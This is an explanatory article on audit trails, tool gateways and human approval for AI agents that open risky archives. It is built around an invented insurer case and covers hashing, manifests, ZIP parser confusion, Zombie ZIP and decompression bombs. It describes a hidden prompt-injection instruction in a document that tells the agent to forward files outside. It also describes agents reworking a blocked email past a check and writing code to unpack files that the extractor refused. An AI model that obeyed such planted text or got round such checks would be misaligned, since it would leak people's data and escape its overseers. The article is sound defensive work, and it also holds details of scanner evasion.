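# Audit trails and human approval in AI pipelines that handle high-risk files

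## What a file-handling agent does and why its work is recorded

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling software tools in a loop. Organisations give agents the files they receive by e-mail or upload, such as archives, office documents and database exports, and have them open, read, summarise and reply to them. Some of these files are high-risk, meaning that they can do harm when software opens them or that they hold data that would do harm in the wrong hands. Two controls address this risk. An audit trail is an ordered record that lets someone who was not there establish what happened and on whose authority. Human approval means the software stops before a risky step and a named person decides whether it goes ahead. Both controls apply to the whole pipeline, which runs from a file's arrival to the final reply or other action and includes all the software around the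 model.

### How an agent works through a file

A language model by itself can only take in and produce text. To open a file or send an e-mail, it needs a surrounding program, which engineers call the harness. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how developers build agents, describes the harness as the runtime environment that supplies control logic, constraints and a means of observing the run.

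The harness gives the model a task and a list of tools. The model writes a tool call, a short structured request that names one tool and its arguments, such as "extract" and the location of an archive. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, which the model uses to write its next call. This repeats until the model writes a final response instead of a call.

The model chooses each tool call based on what the last one returned, rather than following a fixed sequence, so the same archive can lead to different steps on different days. The employee's request and the contents of a stranger's document also sit together in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. Labels mark which text came from the user and which came from a tool, and developers train models to respect these labels, but nothing in how the models work guarantees that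 they will.

In this invented case, an insurer's agent receives an e-mail from a supplier with an attachment called supplier_claims.zip. An employee tells the agent to summarise the attachment and reply to the supplier. The attachment holds four items.

| Item | What it is |
|---|---|
| claims.csv | A plain table with the names and bank details of 1,200 people |
| invoice.xlsm | A spreadsheet with macros, small programs that run inside the spreadsheet application |
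| photos.zip | A second archive, encrypted, which nobody can open without the password |
| notes.docx | A text document with a hidden instruction to send the files to an outside address |

An archive is a file that packs other files, usually in compressed form, and ZIP is the most familiar format. Modern office documents are also ZIP archives, so software can unpack invoice.xlsm and notes.docx into separate parts such as text, images and macro code. Four visible items can therefore contain several dozen parts, and two programs that read the same ZIP file sometimes find different contents.

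Normally, the agent would list the contents, extract them, read the table, pull the cell values from the spreadsheet, get an error from the encrypted photos, read the notes, write a summary and call the tool that sends mail. That makes perhaps eight calls. Something could go wrong at any of them, and other software could record what happened at each one.

To keep a useful record, the pipeline needs a way to identify a file that does not depend on its filename, since anyone can rename a file. It can use a hash, a short value of fixed length that a program computes from the file's bytes. SHA-256, the common choice, returns 256 bits for a file of any size, usually printed as 64 characters. The same bytes always give the same value, but changing one digit of an account number in claims.csv gives a value that looks nothing like the old one. If the supplier later claims to have sent a different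 version, the insurer can hash the disputed copy and compare the result with the value recorded when the file arrived. A match shows that the disputed copy is the file that arrived, but a hash cannot show whether a file is safe.

### Three ways a file can do harm

The oldest danger is that a file can harm the computer that opens it. The macros in invoice.xlsm may install malicious software if a spreadsheet application runs them. A program that only reads the cell values doesn't run the macros, so the risk depends partly on the choice of tool, which the model may make in an agent pipeline. Other files exploit a bug in the program that reads them, or expand on extraction until they fill the disk. Encryption makes these dangers harder to detect. A malware scanner cannot inspect the contents of the encrypted photos.zip, so it cannot distinguish an honest supplier's protected accident pictures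 from an attacker's malware.

A file can also steer the agent. Prompt injection is text placed in a file or web page that the model treats as an instruction. Someone might hide a request in notes.docx to forward the files to an outside address, written in white letters on a white page. The tool that extracts the text returns this request along with everything else. The model may ignore it, but if it complies, it uses the insurer's own mail account and the access that the insurer gave it. A scanner would find no malicious code because the request is written in ordinary English. Researchers have demonstrated a file leak of this kind in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work.

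The remaining danger is that the contents reach the wrong person, which can happen without an attacker. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) begins with a company's agent that reads customer records, drafts an e-mail and sends it for an employee. The next day the recipient reports that the message disclosed information it should not have. In the insurer's case, the supplier sent claims.csv itself, but a reply quoting a few rows could still expose them to others if it goes to a shared mailbox or if someone forged the sender's address.

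These dangers can combine, since the instruction in notes.docx could steer the agent into disclosing claims.csv. Distinguishing them is still useful because they need different defences. Opening files in an isolated environment limits what a macro can reach, but doesn't keep account numbers out of a summary. Checking outgoing messages for account numbers catches that summary, but happens too late to stop the macro. A good malware scanner protects an insurer against only one item in this archive, and a policy of rejecting encrypted attachments partly addresses a second.

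### An audit trail and a debugging log

Most agent software already writes some kind of log, but that log may not be an adequate audit trail. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives several definitions of *audit trail*. The loosest requires only a record of who used a system and what they did in a given period, so a list of logins with a few commands would meet it. The strictest requires a chronological record sufficient to reconstruct and examine a security-relevant transaction from its start to its result, and even a large log can fail to meet it.

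A debugging log serves a different purpose from an audit trail. Developers use it to find out why a run crashed or took too long, and generally the same team writes it and reads it. They know the system and can fill gaps from memory or run the task again. They can reasonably keep only the errors, or one run in a hundred, shorten long results and delete everything after a week. An internal investigator, a regulator or a court may read an audit trail months later, with no memory of the run and perhaps some doubt about the people who kept the record. They cannot run the task again and expect the same steps. Some laws also require organisations to keep logs, and those requirements apply even when they are inconvenient for developers.

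Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) make a similar distinction in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*. They observe that experiment-tracking tools mostly serve developers' needs and leave out governance, meaning who approved a change, on what conditions and why. Their definition of an audit trail puts approvals and waivers in the same record as technical events. In one of their scenarios, a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank must know which version of the model was running, what its settings were and who approved it, but this information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and e-mail threads. The trail they design follows a model from training to deployment. Nian and colleagues point out that it does not cover an agent's individual tool calls, which the insurer would have to examine.

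Suppose the insurer's log contains the line "send_email, success, 412 ms". That is enough for a developer looking for a slow server, but an investigator also needs the recipient, the attachments and the name of whoever allowed the message. Nian and colleagues call such an action covered but not recoverable, because the log records that a call took place but omits its arguments and result. They also describe a subtler gap. A policy check blocks an agent's e-mail, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second attempt. If the log keeps only the successful send, readers cannot tell an ordinary message from one that the agent reworked to get past a check.

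The paper also proves a small proposition about missing fields. Under the rule "every message to an outside address needs prior approval", an auditor may find that the insurer complied, that it broke the rule, or that the record is not enough to tell. The third result occurs whenever none of the relevant entries contains a field the rule depends on, here the approval, and logging more events of the same kind does not help. The result is not deep, as the paper acknowledges, but it means that an organisation has to know which questions it will want to answer before it decides what to record.

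*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording what agents do, separates evidence that supports a decision from events that merely influenced it. The raw record, called an agent trace, includes the instructions, the documents retrieved, the tool calls with their outputs, and the final response. Listing these in order shows the sequence of events but not which of them justified the agent's actions. If the agent mailed the files to an outside address, and the trace shows that address in notes.docx but nowhere in the employee's request, an investigator can tell that the document influenced the action and that nothing the employee wrote authorised it.

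The same stream of events can feed both a developer's dashboard and an audit trail, provided that nobody is allowed to drop, shorten or edit the events the audit needs. However, a trail complete enough to show what the agent read may contain the bank details of 1,200 people. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this conflict with data-protection principles but do not resolve it.

### Why approval and recording depend on each other

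An agent acts through tool calls, so the natural place for both audit trails and human approval is between the model and its tools. Software placed there, called a tool gateway, receives each call before it runs and can record it, refuse it or hold it until a person decides. What the gateway can control depends on how the tools are built. If a tool lets the agent run any program with internet access, that program can send data out without another tool call for the gateway to inspect.

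Nian and colleagues tested such a gateway, called Aegis. It collects the text from a call's arguments, scans it for signs of risk and applies the organisation's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or marks it as pending, which sends it to a human reviewer. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the test set before they had any effect, and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2 per cent). The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, whereas a model typically takes one to thirty seconds to answer.

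The delay is the most useful of these figures because it shows that checking every call would not make agents too slow. The perfect score on the 48 attacks deserves less weight. The authors tested their own gateway on a curated set, and they say independent replication would strengthen their case. Even if the attacks had been a random sample of real ones, a perfect score would be compatible with a true miss rate of about 6 per cent.

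With the gateway in place, the insurer's agent still reads notes.docx and calls the mail tool with the outside address and all four files attached. If the gateway only keeps records, the insurer gets an exact account of the leak, including the time to the second and the hash of each attachment. The insurer can use it to establish whose details were leaked and whom to warn, but not to undo the leak.

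Approval without a record fails less visibly. Suppose the gateway holds the call and a manager clicks "approve", but nothing stores what she saw. A month later, one of the 1,200 people reports a fraud. The manager remembers approving a summary for the supplier. She may be right, and the agent changed the attachments afterwards. The screen may have shown the message but not the files, or she may have approved forty requests that morning and read few of them. Nobody can now find out which happened, or how often reviewers at this insurer stop a dangerous call.

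Nian and colleagues accept that blocking matters a great deal, but argue that someone must also be able to explain a blocked call, trace an allowed one, and find out who overruled the software. This answers the objection that prevention deserves most of the money because a leak that never happens needs no investigation. Their argument seems right, and it gets stronger as the blocking gets worse, because rules and reviewers both make mistakes and an organisation without records learns only of those that somebody outside complains about.

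### High-risk files and the EU's "high-risk" systems

The European Union's AI Act also uses the term "high-risk", but applies it to AI systems, regardless of which files they handle. The European Commission's *Article 6* page lists two ways a system can qualify. The first covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the law requires an outside assessment before sale. The second covers the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. There are exceptions, such as for narrow procedural tasks, but a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. According to Commission guidance, the classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which is the use its provider intends for it.

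Insurance illustrates the difference between the two meanings. Annex III lists risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) exclude health insurance claims management, motor insurance and home insurance from that entry. On this reading, an agent that only summarises claims files and answers suppliers would not be high-risk under the insurance entry, whatever supplier_claims.zip contains, but an agent that set health premiums would be, even if every file it opened were harmless. Adding a fraud-detection feature to the pricing agent would not change its high-risk classification.

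This reading is provisional. Lehtmets (2026) reported in a newsletter that the Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June. The Act had set a deadline of 2 February 2026 for the guidelines. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the date the duties start for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Data-protection law already applies to the bank details in claims.csv, whichever class the agent falls into.

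## Hashing an archive and listing its contents

The insurer's audit trail should begin before the agent reads anything. When supplier_claims.zip arrives, ordinary software with no language model can hash the archive and create a manifest, which lists the path, size, type and hash of each item inside. Later entries in the trail, such as a tool call that opens notes.docx or a manager's approval of an attachment, can then refer to an exact item and not just to a filename.

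### From received bytes to a manifest

Intake starts by storing the bytes as they arrived, where the rest of the pipeline can read but not change them. For an e-mail, that means the whole raw message. An e-mail with attachments is one long text in a format called MIME. A parser, the part of a program that works out a file's structure, has to find where each attachment begins and how the sender encoded it, and different parsers can make different mistakes. *PickleFuzzer* (2026), a paper on another file format, cites work by Andarzian and colleagues on discrepancies between the MIME parsers used to detect malicious e-mail. An insurer that keeps only the extracted attachment can't go back and check whether the parser extracted it correctly.

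The pipeline then computes the SHA-256 hash of the stored bytes, before any other tool opens them. Mail filters sometimes remove macros or rewrite links, and an office application can alter a document by saving it. A hash computed after such a change identifies the altered copy. If the insurer's mail filter processes files before the pipeline receives them, even the first hash identifies what the filter delivered, which may not be what the supplier sent. The insurer can compute the hash before the filter runs or, if that isn't possible, keep the filter's log.

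Next, a program called an extractor unpacks a copy of the archive. Extractors have bugs, so the program should run in isolation to limit what an attacker who exploits one can reach. For instance, the pipeline can run it in a virtual machine with no network connection, stored passwords or other customers' files, and delete the machine after each archive. The extractor also needs limits on output, time and number of items.

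The extractor hashes each item as it comes out and checks whether it is an archive. If it is, the extractor processes its contents the same way. This applies to photos.zip and to the two office documents, invoice.xlsm and notes.docx. When everything is unpacked, the extractor writes the manifest, and the pipeline stores it beside the original.

The agent should have no part in hashing the archive or listing its contents. If it chose the extraction tool and reported the results, the hidden instruction in notes.docx could affect the list that investigators would later use to find that instruction.

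### What a matching hash proves

In practice, two files with the same SHA-256 hash contain the same bytes. Some different files must share a hash, because there are more possible files than hash values, but nobody has published such a pair. The older MD5 hash no longer gives that assurance. Albertini's *Inside Out; or, Abusing archive file formats* describes an earlier demonstration in which a PDF document, a Windows program, an image and a video all had the same MD5 hash. An organisation that recorded only the MD5 hash could not prove that its reviewer had approved the document rather than the program.

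A hash can help to show that a file is dangerous, but not that it is safe. Security companies publish hashes of known malware, and a match is good evidence that a file is malicious, but an attacker can change one byte to produce a hash that is on no list. A match with a stored hash also does not show where a file came from, because someone who forges the supplier's address and attaches a genuine old file will produce a match too. To establish origin, the insurer needs a digital signature, or a hash that the supplier confirms through another channel, such as a telephone call. Any comparison also assumes that nobody has altered the stored hash, a problem that hash chains address.

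A different archive hash doesn't necessarily mean that the contents have changed. If the supplier packs the same four files again tomorrow, the new archive will probably have a different hash. In *Slippery ZIPs and Sticky Tar-Pits*, a white paper from the Python Software Foundation, Larson explains that the order of entries, the system clock, the user and the version of the packing tool can all change an archive's bytes. The hashes of the individual files would still match, so the insurer could show that the contents were the same.

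The Go programming language's packaging system reduces this comparison to one value, called a DirHash. The system lists the names of all extracted files with their SHA-256 hashes, then hashes the list. Two archives with the same files get the same DirHash, even if their timestamps or file order differ. Larson notes that the method does not account for links, empty directories or archives whose contents depend on the program that extracts them.

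Item hashes can also identify files leaving the pipeline. If the agent attaches claims.csv to an outgoing message under the name summary.txt, the tool gateway can hash the attachment and find that hash in the manifest. This fails if the agent copies a few rows into a new file, because the new file has a different hash.

### The manifest of the supplier's archive

A useful manifest records the following for every item.

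| Field | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Path as written | The name exactly as it stands in the archive, with all its dots and slashes |
| Path as normalised | The location that the name resolves to, in one standard notation |
| Size | The packed size, the unpacked size that the archive declares, and the number of bytes that actually came out |
| Type | The type that the filename suggests, and the type that the extractor detects from the bytes |
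| Compression method | Usually "stored" (no compression) or "DEFLATE", the common ZIP method |
| Encryption flag | Whether the archive marks the item as encrypted |
| Nesting depth | 0 for the received file, 1 for the items in it, 2 for the items in those |
| Hash | The SHA-256 of the unpacked bytes |
| Parent hash | The SHA-256 of the archive that held the item |
| Extractor | The name and version of the program that did the unpacking |
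| Errors | Any warning, failure or limit that the extractor ran into |

The sender controls the declared path, size and type, so the manifest records a measured or recomputed value beside each. A difference is not necessarily a sign of an attack, but it means that a later program may be relying on a false description. Gannon (2024), in *Malware Exploit Bypasses SEGs Leaving Organizations at Risk*, reports a campaign in which attackers emailed a ZIP file that a mail gateway did not block because it identified the contents as an MPEG video.

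Detection can also return two correct answers for one file. Larson explains that a ZIP's table of contents is at the end, so a ZIP can follow a complete Windows program in the same file. The detected type then depends on whether the file is read from the front or the back. Self-extracting archives are a legitimate use of this structure, so the type field must allow more than one value.

The full manifest for supplier_claims.zip has 37 rows: one each for the archive, its four items, 14 parts of the spreadsheet, 12 parts of the text document and six encrypted images. The nine rows below have invented values, and each hash is cut to its first four characters.

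| Item | Depth | Packed / declared / actual bytes | Declared / detected type | Method | Encrypted | Hash | Parent | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| supplier_claims.zip | 0 | – / – / 2,901,255 | ZIP / ZIP | – | no | 4b1e | – | none |
| claims.csv | 1 | 38,112 / 97,318 / 97,318 | CSV / text | DEFLATE | no | c07a | 4b1e | none |
| invoice.xlsm | 1 | 45,390 / 48,206 / 48,206 | macro spreadsheet / same | DEFLATE | no | 91d3 | 4b1e | none |
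| xl/worksheets/sheet1.xml | 2 | 3,905 / 21,480 / 21,480 | XML / XML | DEFLATE | no | 58b6 | 91d3 | none |
| xl/vbaProject.bin | 2 | 9,871 / 24,064 / 24,064 | binary / macro code | DEFLATE | no | e85f | 91d3 | none |
| photos.zip | 1 | 2,803,117 / 2,803,117 / 2,803,117 | ZIP / ZIP | stored | no | 2f6c | 4b1e | none |
| IMG_0417.jpg | 2 | 480,766 / 481,902 / unknown | JPEG / unknown | DEFLATE | yes | none | 2f6c | password required |
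| notes.docx | 1 | 14,226 / 15,870 / 15,870 | text document / same | DEFLATE | no | d319 | 4b1e | none |
| word/document.xml | 2 | 2,417 / 9,344 / 9,344 | XML / XML | DEFLATE | no | 7ab0 | d319 | none |

The table omits the normalised path and extractor fields because the normalised paths in this archive are the same as the written ones, and the same extractor handled every row.

The file photos.zip has a hash because hashing needs only the file's bytes, not the password. The images inside have no hashes because the extractor couldn't decrypt them, but their names and sizes are visible because ordinary ZIP encryption hides only the contents of files. Without the error field, an empty hash could mean that the extractor failed or skipped the item, or that someone deleted the value. "Password required" shows that the extractor tried, and the pipeline can use the same entry to decide whether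 to process the item further.

The manifest also reveals the macros, because it lists vbaProject.bin, the file where Excel stores them. The extractor found this file without running anything. But every row for claims.csv and notes.docx looks ordinary, because a list of names, sizes and hashes can't reveal bank details or a sentence in white text inside a file.

### Why one archive can have several manifests

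A manifest depends on both the archive and the extractor, so the extractor's name and version belong in the manifest.

A ZIP file contains two descriptions of its contents. Each packed file follows a local header with its name, size and compression method. The central directory, a table of contents at the end of the archive, repeats much of this information and gives the position of each file. A short end record follows it. heise online's *Archive abysses* explains that parsers traditionally work from back to front, finding the end record first. Some programs start at the front and unpack each file as its local header arrives, so they can begin before a download finishes. In a normal archive both methods produce the same files, but the two descriptions can differ.

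Larson suggests thinking of an archive as a series of instructions to a file system. A program can append a new version of notes.docx without removing the old one, and the archive is still valid with two entries of the same name. It can also delete a file by removing its entry from the central directory while leaving its bytes in place. These features made sense when people split large archives across floppy disks, and they remain for compatibility with old files.

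A vulnerability reported in 2025 affected uv, a program that installs Python software. Python packages are ZIP files, and up to version 0.8.5 uv unpacked them from front to back without checking them against the central directory. According to Miggo's *CVE-2025-54368*, which reproduces the security advisory, an attacker could build a package that gave legitimate files to some installers and malicious files to others, and choose which installers to target. The package's hash would always be the same, but a malware scanner that read the package in the usual way could approve one set of files while uv installed another.

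Astral, which develops uv, fixed the flaw in version 0.8.6 and rated the risk for most users as low. PyPI's *Preventing ZIP parser confusion attacks on Python package installers* (2025) reports no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw through PyPI, the main public repository of Python packages.

*My ZIP isn't your ZIP* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2025) investigated how many programs have this problem using differential testing, which means giving the same input to several implementations and looking for different results. The study's tool, ZipDiff, is a fuzzer, a program that generates large numbers of unusual inputs. It altered ZIP files, ran each one through 50 parsers written in 19 programming languages, and compared the extracted files. According to the study's artifact appendix, each parser ran in its own container, and the main experiment took five 24-hour sessions for each of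 three versions of the fuzzer.

From the results, You and colleagues identified 14 types of ambiguity, ten of them new, in three categories. They then built sample files for every type and tested all 50 parsers on them. Of the 1,225 possible pairs of parsers, 1,221 disagreed on at least one type. The *ZipDiff* code carries the conference's badge for reproduced results.

That is 99.7 per cent of pairs of parsers. Because the samples were built to cause disagreement, the figure does not measure how common ambiguous archives are. It does mean that an attacker who knows which scanner and extractor an organisation uses can almost certainly find a file that the two read differently.

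The paper demonstrates five real-world uses of this, including getting a file past e-mail security gateways, falsifying the content of office documents and impersonating extensions for the VS Code editor. Gmail, Coremail and Zoho paid rewards for the reports. In another case, a tampered Java archive still passed the signature check in Spring Boot, a framework for Java applications. Spring (2024) confirmed that content signed by one signer could appear to be signed by another, but only in applications with custom code for checking nested archives.

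The closest case to the insurer's notes.docx involves LibreOffice, a free office suite. When a document's central directory is damaged, LibreOffice offers to repair the file by scanning for local headers. LibreOffice's *CVE-2024-7788* (2024) describes how an attacker could construct a signed document for which LibreOffice would show a misleading signature status after repair. LibreOffice could therefore read the same file in two ways, depending on whether the user clicked "repair".

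You et al. propose seven mitigation strategies, and some vendors have made their own fixes. LibreOffice now treats all signatures as invalid in repair mode. Go's *Vulnerability Report* (2024) says that Go's ZIP library now rejects certain invalid files that it used to read differently from most other tools. PyPI went furthest by refusing uploads of whole classes of ambiguous archive, including those with duplicate filenames, local headers that do not match the central directory, extra data after the end of the archive, or more than one end record.

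Before PyPI introduced these rules, Larson tested its 15,000 most downloaded projects against them. Of the 13,468 that published ZIP files, eight had a problem, and in four of those the only fault was a file missing from the package's own list of contents. This is encouraging, but most Python packages are built with a handful of standard tools, while suppliers' attachments come from scanners, accounting programs and old office software. An insurer should therefore count how many of its own files the rules would reject before it copies PyPI's policy.

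### Zombie ZIP and the meaning of a clean scan

In March 2026 Chris Aziz of Bombadil Systems published "Zombie ZIP", an archive whose header gives the compression method as "stored" although the contents are compressed with DEFLATE. A scanner that relies on the header searches the compressed bytes as if they were the original file, so known malware no longer matches any signature.

Aziz tested the file on 51 antivirus engines through VirusTotal, a service that submits one file to many scanners. According to SC Media's *‘Zombie ZIP’ slips malware past 98% of antivirus engines*, only one engine, Kingsoft, detected the contents. Six days after disclosure, Tom's Hardware's *Zombie ZIP vulnerability lets compressed malware leisurely stroll past 95% of antivirus* (2026) reported that 60 of 63 engines missed them. Detections had risen from one to three, but the second test used more engines, so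 it is unclear from the counts alone whether any vendor had fixed its product.

The method was given the number CVE-2026-0866 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, but the number was later withdrawn. The objection was that an ordinary recipient cannot open the file either. 7-Zip, WinRAR and similar tools follow the header and stop with an error, so the attacker needs a special program, called a loader, already running on the victim's computer. Malwarebytes' *Zombie ZIP method can fool antivirus during the first scan* (2026) argues that this makes it almost impossible to infect a system that is not already compromised, and that antivirus software can still catch the loader, or the malware once the loader unpacks it. Malwarebytes sells antivirus software and says that its products detected both files.

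INCIBE's *CVE-2026-0866* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's catalogue, shows that the CVE number was rejected on 18 March. Six days later, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) withdrew its original warning. Its *Retraction of "Antivirus and Endpoint Detection and Response Archive Scanning Engines ..."* (2026) explains that the warning rested on a mistaken belief that the standard tools in Windows and Linux could extract the file. CERT/CC now calls the technique obfuscation, but still advises vendors to alert users to malformed headers. Cisco, whose ClamAV scanner cannot read such files, similarly calls the report a suggestion for hardening its product.

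The two sides agree on nearly all the facts. Aziz objects that a security product reports "no malware" when malware is present and easy to recover. CERT/CC replies that the false report does not by itself give anyone access to a system. CERT/CC seems right about the danger to a normal desktop, but Aziz's point matters more for an audit trail, because the insurer would have recorded a clean scan of something the scanner never read. The accurate entry is "could not inspect", as with the encrypted photographs.

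An agent also calls for more caution than a desktop because many agents can write and run short programs. If the normal extractor returns an error, the agent may try another way to open the file. A few lines of code are enough to ignore the declared method and decompress the data anyway, and by writing them the agent would supply the missing loader. This is an inference from how such agents work, not a reported attack, but it supports a rule that the agent may not unpack anything the intake extractor has failed to unpack.

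A manifest that records each file's compression method, packed size and unpacked size is enough to detect the trick without a malware signature. In *Analyzing "Zombie Zip" Files (CVE-2026-0866)*, Stevens (2026) examined a sample containing EICAR, a harmless test file that antivirus products detect by agreement. The header gave the method as stored, meaning uncompressed, with a packed size of 70 bytes and an unpacked size of 68. An unencrypted stored file must have equal packed and unpacked sizes, so these sizes were inconsistent with the stated method. In the insurer's manifest, photos.zip is listed as stored and its two sizes match.

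### Comparing a second parser

Since the contents of an archive depend partly on the parser, the pipeline should record which parser it used, run a second one, and treat any difference between their results as a finding. Each parser produces a list of normalised paths with their hashes, and a program looks for entries that appear in only one list or have different hashes. If both parsers find notes.docx but one returns hash d319 and the other a06e, the archive contains two documents under one name, and the manifest should keep both.

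The choice of the second parser matters more than the number of parsers, because two products built on the same library will share its mistakes. The most informative second parser is the program that will open the file later, which at the insurer might be the archive tool built into Windows. SC Media reports that some of the archives criminals used earlier in 2026 to spread malware called Gootloader consisted of up to 1,000 identical ZIP files joined end to end, with damaged end records and inconsistent metadata. 7-Zip and WinRAR failed on them, but the Windows tool could extract the malware. A pipeline that treated a failed extraction as "nothing found" would have passed these files to users who could open them with the Windows tool.

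Some disagreements between parsers will have harmless causes. Old archives store accented letters in several encodings, so two parsers may give the same file different names, and some tools list empty folders while others skip them. If all the hashes match and only a name differs, the finding should have a lower priority than a difference in content. How often a company sees these harmless differences depends on its suppliers, and there is no good published figure for business e-mail.

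Even if two parsers agree on an archive's contents, a third could read it differently. A safer design parses the original fewer times. The insurer can give the malware scanner and the agent the extracted items instead of the archive, so that both receive the same bytes. If an archive must be passed on, the pipeline can build a new one from the extracted items and keep the original as evidence. Rebuilding removes the ambiguity but breaks any digital signature on the archive, so it suits a folder of claims better than a signed contract.

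Another option is a stricter parser. Larson reports that ronomon/zip had the fewest disagreements in the ZipDiff tests. Its developers chose to reject many ambiguous files, even though this reduced compatibility. A strict parser is a good second check even where it rejects too many files for the business to use it alone.

The problem also occurs outside ZIP files. *PickleFuzzer* describes a test of 15 URL parsers in which discrepancies between the parsers could help an attacker get past a scanner. The same precaution therefore makes sense for links inside documents and for other file formats that one program checks and another opens.

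### Paths that lead out of the folder

An archive supplies the name under which each file should be saved, and that name can include a path. ISEC's *Disguises Zip Past Path Traversal* gives the example of an entry named "../../../tmp/abc". In most systems ".." means "the folder above", so an extractor that follows this name literally goes up three folders and writes outside the intended folder. This is called path traversal, and it could let a supplier's archive overwrite the agent's settings or another customer's file. Links, which are entries that point to another location, can have the same effect. They can also make a program that opens an extracted file read a confidential one elsewhere on the machine.

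Checking each path before writing is the obvious defence, but it has proved hard to get right. Python's module for extracting TAR archives had a path traversal flaw with a catalogue number from 2007. The developers eventually added filters that reject or alter dangerous entries, and Python 3.14 applies the strictest of them by default. Larson's list of recent vulnerabilities still includes four ways round the filters, one of which allowed writing to arbitrary locations and was rated "critical".

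It is better for the extractor to save each item under its own hash than under the sender's file name, and to keep the original path only as text in the manifest. For example, word/document.xml becomes a file whose name starts with 7ab0. A path containing "../" then can't cause a file to be written outside the extraction folder. The pipeline should still record such a path exactly as written and flag it, because legitimate archiving tools seldom produce one. The extractor records links in the manifest as links and does not follow them.

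### Limits on expansion

A small archive can unpack into an enormous amount of data. How small depends on DEFLATE, which saves space by replacing a repeated stretch of data with a reference to its earlier appearance. The documentation of zlib, a widely used DEFLATE library, gives the greatest length of one such reference as 258 bytes. A reference has two parts, a length and a distance, and each needs at least one bit. In the best case, therefore, two bits of compressed data produce 258 bytes of output. One byte has eight bits and so holds four references:

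4 × 258 = 1,032

DEFLATE's maximum compression ratio is about 1,032 to 1. The zlib documentation lists the same theoretical limit and describes a test in which 50 MB of zeros shrank to roughly 49 KB. At the maximum ratio, a 10 MB attachment expands to about 10.3 GB, which is inconvenient for a server but rarely enough to crash it.

Nesting archives multiplies their compression ratios. A very repetitive file is still repetitive after compression, so compressing it again shrinks it further. Two layers have a theoretical maximum of 1,032 × 1,032, or about 1.07 million to 1. The pipeline should therefore measure expansion against the bytes it originally received. If it checked each layer separately with a limit of 50 to 1, an archive could expand 49 times at each of two layers, or 2,401 to 1 overall, without exceeding the limit.

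An attacker can exceed the DEFLATE ceiling without nesting. Larson describes archives of 10 MB that unpack into hundreds of terabytes, a ratio of more than ten million to one. The central directory can list the same packed data thousands or millions of times under different names, and no single item looks extraordinary. The manifest allows a quick test for this. If the packed sizes of all the items add up to more than the size of the archive, some items must overlap.

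Other archives never finish unpacking. Until 2025, Python's TAR module accepted negative positions, which could make it reread the same part of an archive forever. A size limit does not reliably stop this, so the extractor also needs a time limit that another program enforces.

PyPI currently allows a ratio of 50 to 1, which Larson says leaves room for packages with a lot of data. The right numbers are a matter of judgement, but these would be reasonable starting values for an office that mostly receives documents and photographs.

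| Limit | Starting value |
|---|---|
| Total output from one received file | 2 GB |
| Total output compared with received bytes | 50 to 1, once output exceeds 10 MB |
| Number of items | 10,000 |
| Nesting depth | 5 |
| Time | 60 seconds |

The 10 MB threshold is needed because a small, harmless spreadsheet with thousands of identical rows can compress by more than 50 to 1. The supplier's archive, with a depth of 2 and 37 items, is well within all of these limits. A company can record violations for a few weeks without enforcing the limits, then adjust them to suit its own mail. Larson took this approach at PyPI, where a service scanned new uploads before the stricter rules took effect.

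The extractor has to count bytes as they come out, because the sender can declare a false size. It can also hash each item in chunks as it unpacks, so it never has to hold the full expanded item in memory or on disk. When it reaches a limit, it should stop, record which limit it reached and how far it had got, and mark the whole manifest as incomplete. Without that mark, an attacker could put a huge file of zeros at the front of an archive and malware behind it, and the manifest would end at the zeros and make the archive look almost empty.

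## Deciding which files need a person

Once the manifest is complete, the pipeline must assign each item one of four outcomes. It can process the file, so that the agent works on it with its usual tools. It can process the file with limits, for example by giving the agent a spreadsheet's cell values without the macros, or by withdrawing the mail tool while the agent reads. It can escalate, stopping and passing the decision to a named person. Or it can refuse the file, so that the agent never receives it and the original stays in storage as evidence. For a tool call or a reply, the matching verdicts are allow, redact, escalate and block.

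Limiting what the agent can do often achieves more than sending every doubtful file to a reviewer. Reviewers cost money, miss some harmful files and refuse some harmless ones. If the agent cannot run macros, for example, nobody has to work out whether a macro is malicious.

### Signals that feed the decision

Some signals, such as macros and encryption, come straight from the manifest, while others need a scan of the contents. Account numbers are fairly easy to find. For example, an IBAN, the standard European account number, contains two check digits, so a program can tell most real ones from other long strings. A program can find hidden text by comparing the words stored in a document with those visible on the rendered page.

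The outcomes below are starting points and a matter of judgement.

| Signal | Where it comes from | A harmless explanation | Usual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active content, such as macros | Manifest | Many forms and invoices calculate totals with macros | Process with limits |
| Encryption | Manifest error field | The sender is protecting personal data | Escalate |
| Parser disagreement | Comparison of two manifests | Old software encoded the names differently | Refuse if the contents differ, otherwise record it |
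| Type mismatch | Declared and detected type | Somebody typed the wrong file extension | Refuse if a program poses as a document |
| Unfamiliar or unverified origin | Mail server's checks on the sender, past correspondence | A new supplier | Treat the other signals more strictly |
| Data label or personal data | A "confidential" mark, a search for account numbers | The file is meant to hold such data | Limit where the data may go |
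| Suspected prompt injection | Hidden-text check, classifier | A document about computer security quotes an attack | Refuse, or remove the passage |
| Intended action | The tool call at the gateway | An employee asked for it | Depends on destination and reversibility |

Most of these signals have an innocent cause far more often than not, so refusing a file on any single signal would stop a lot of ordinary business. The absence of a signal also proves little, since a file may lack a "confidential" mark only because the supplier doesn't mark its files.

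### Reversibility and destination

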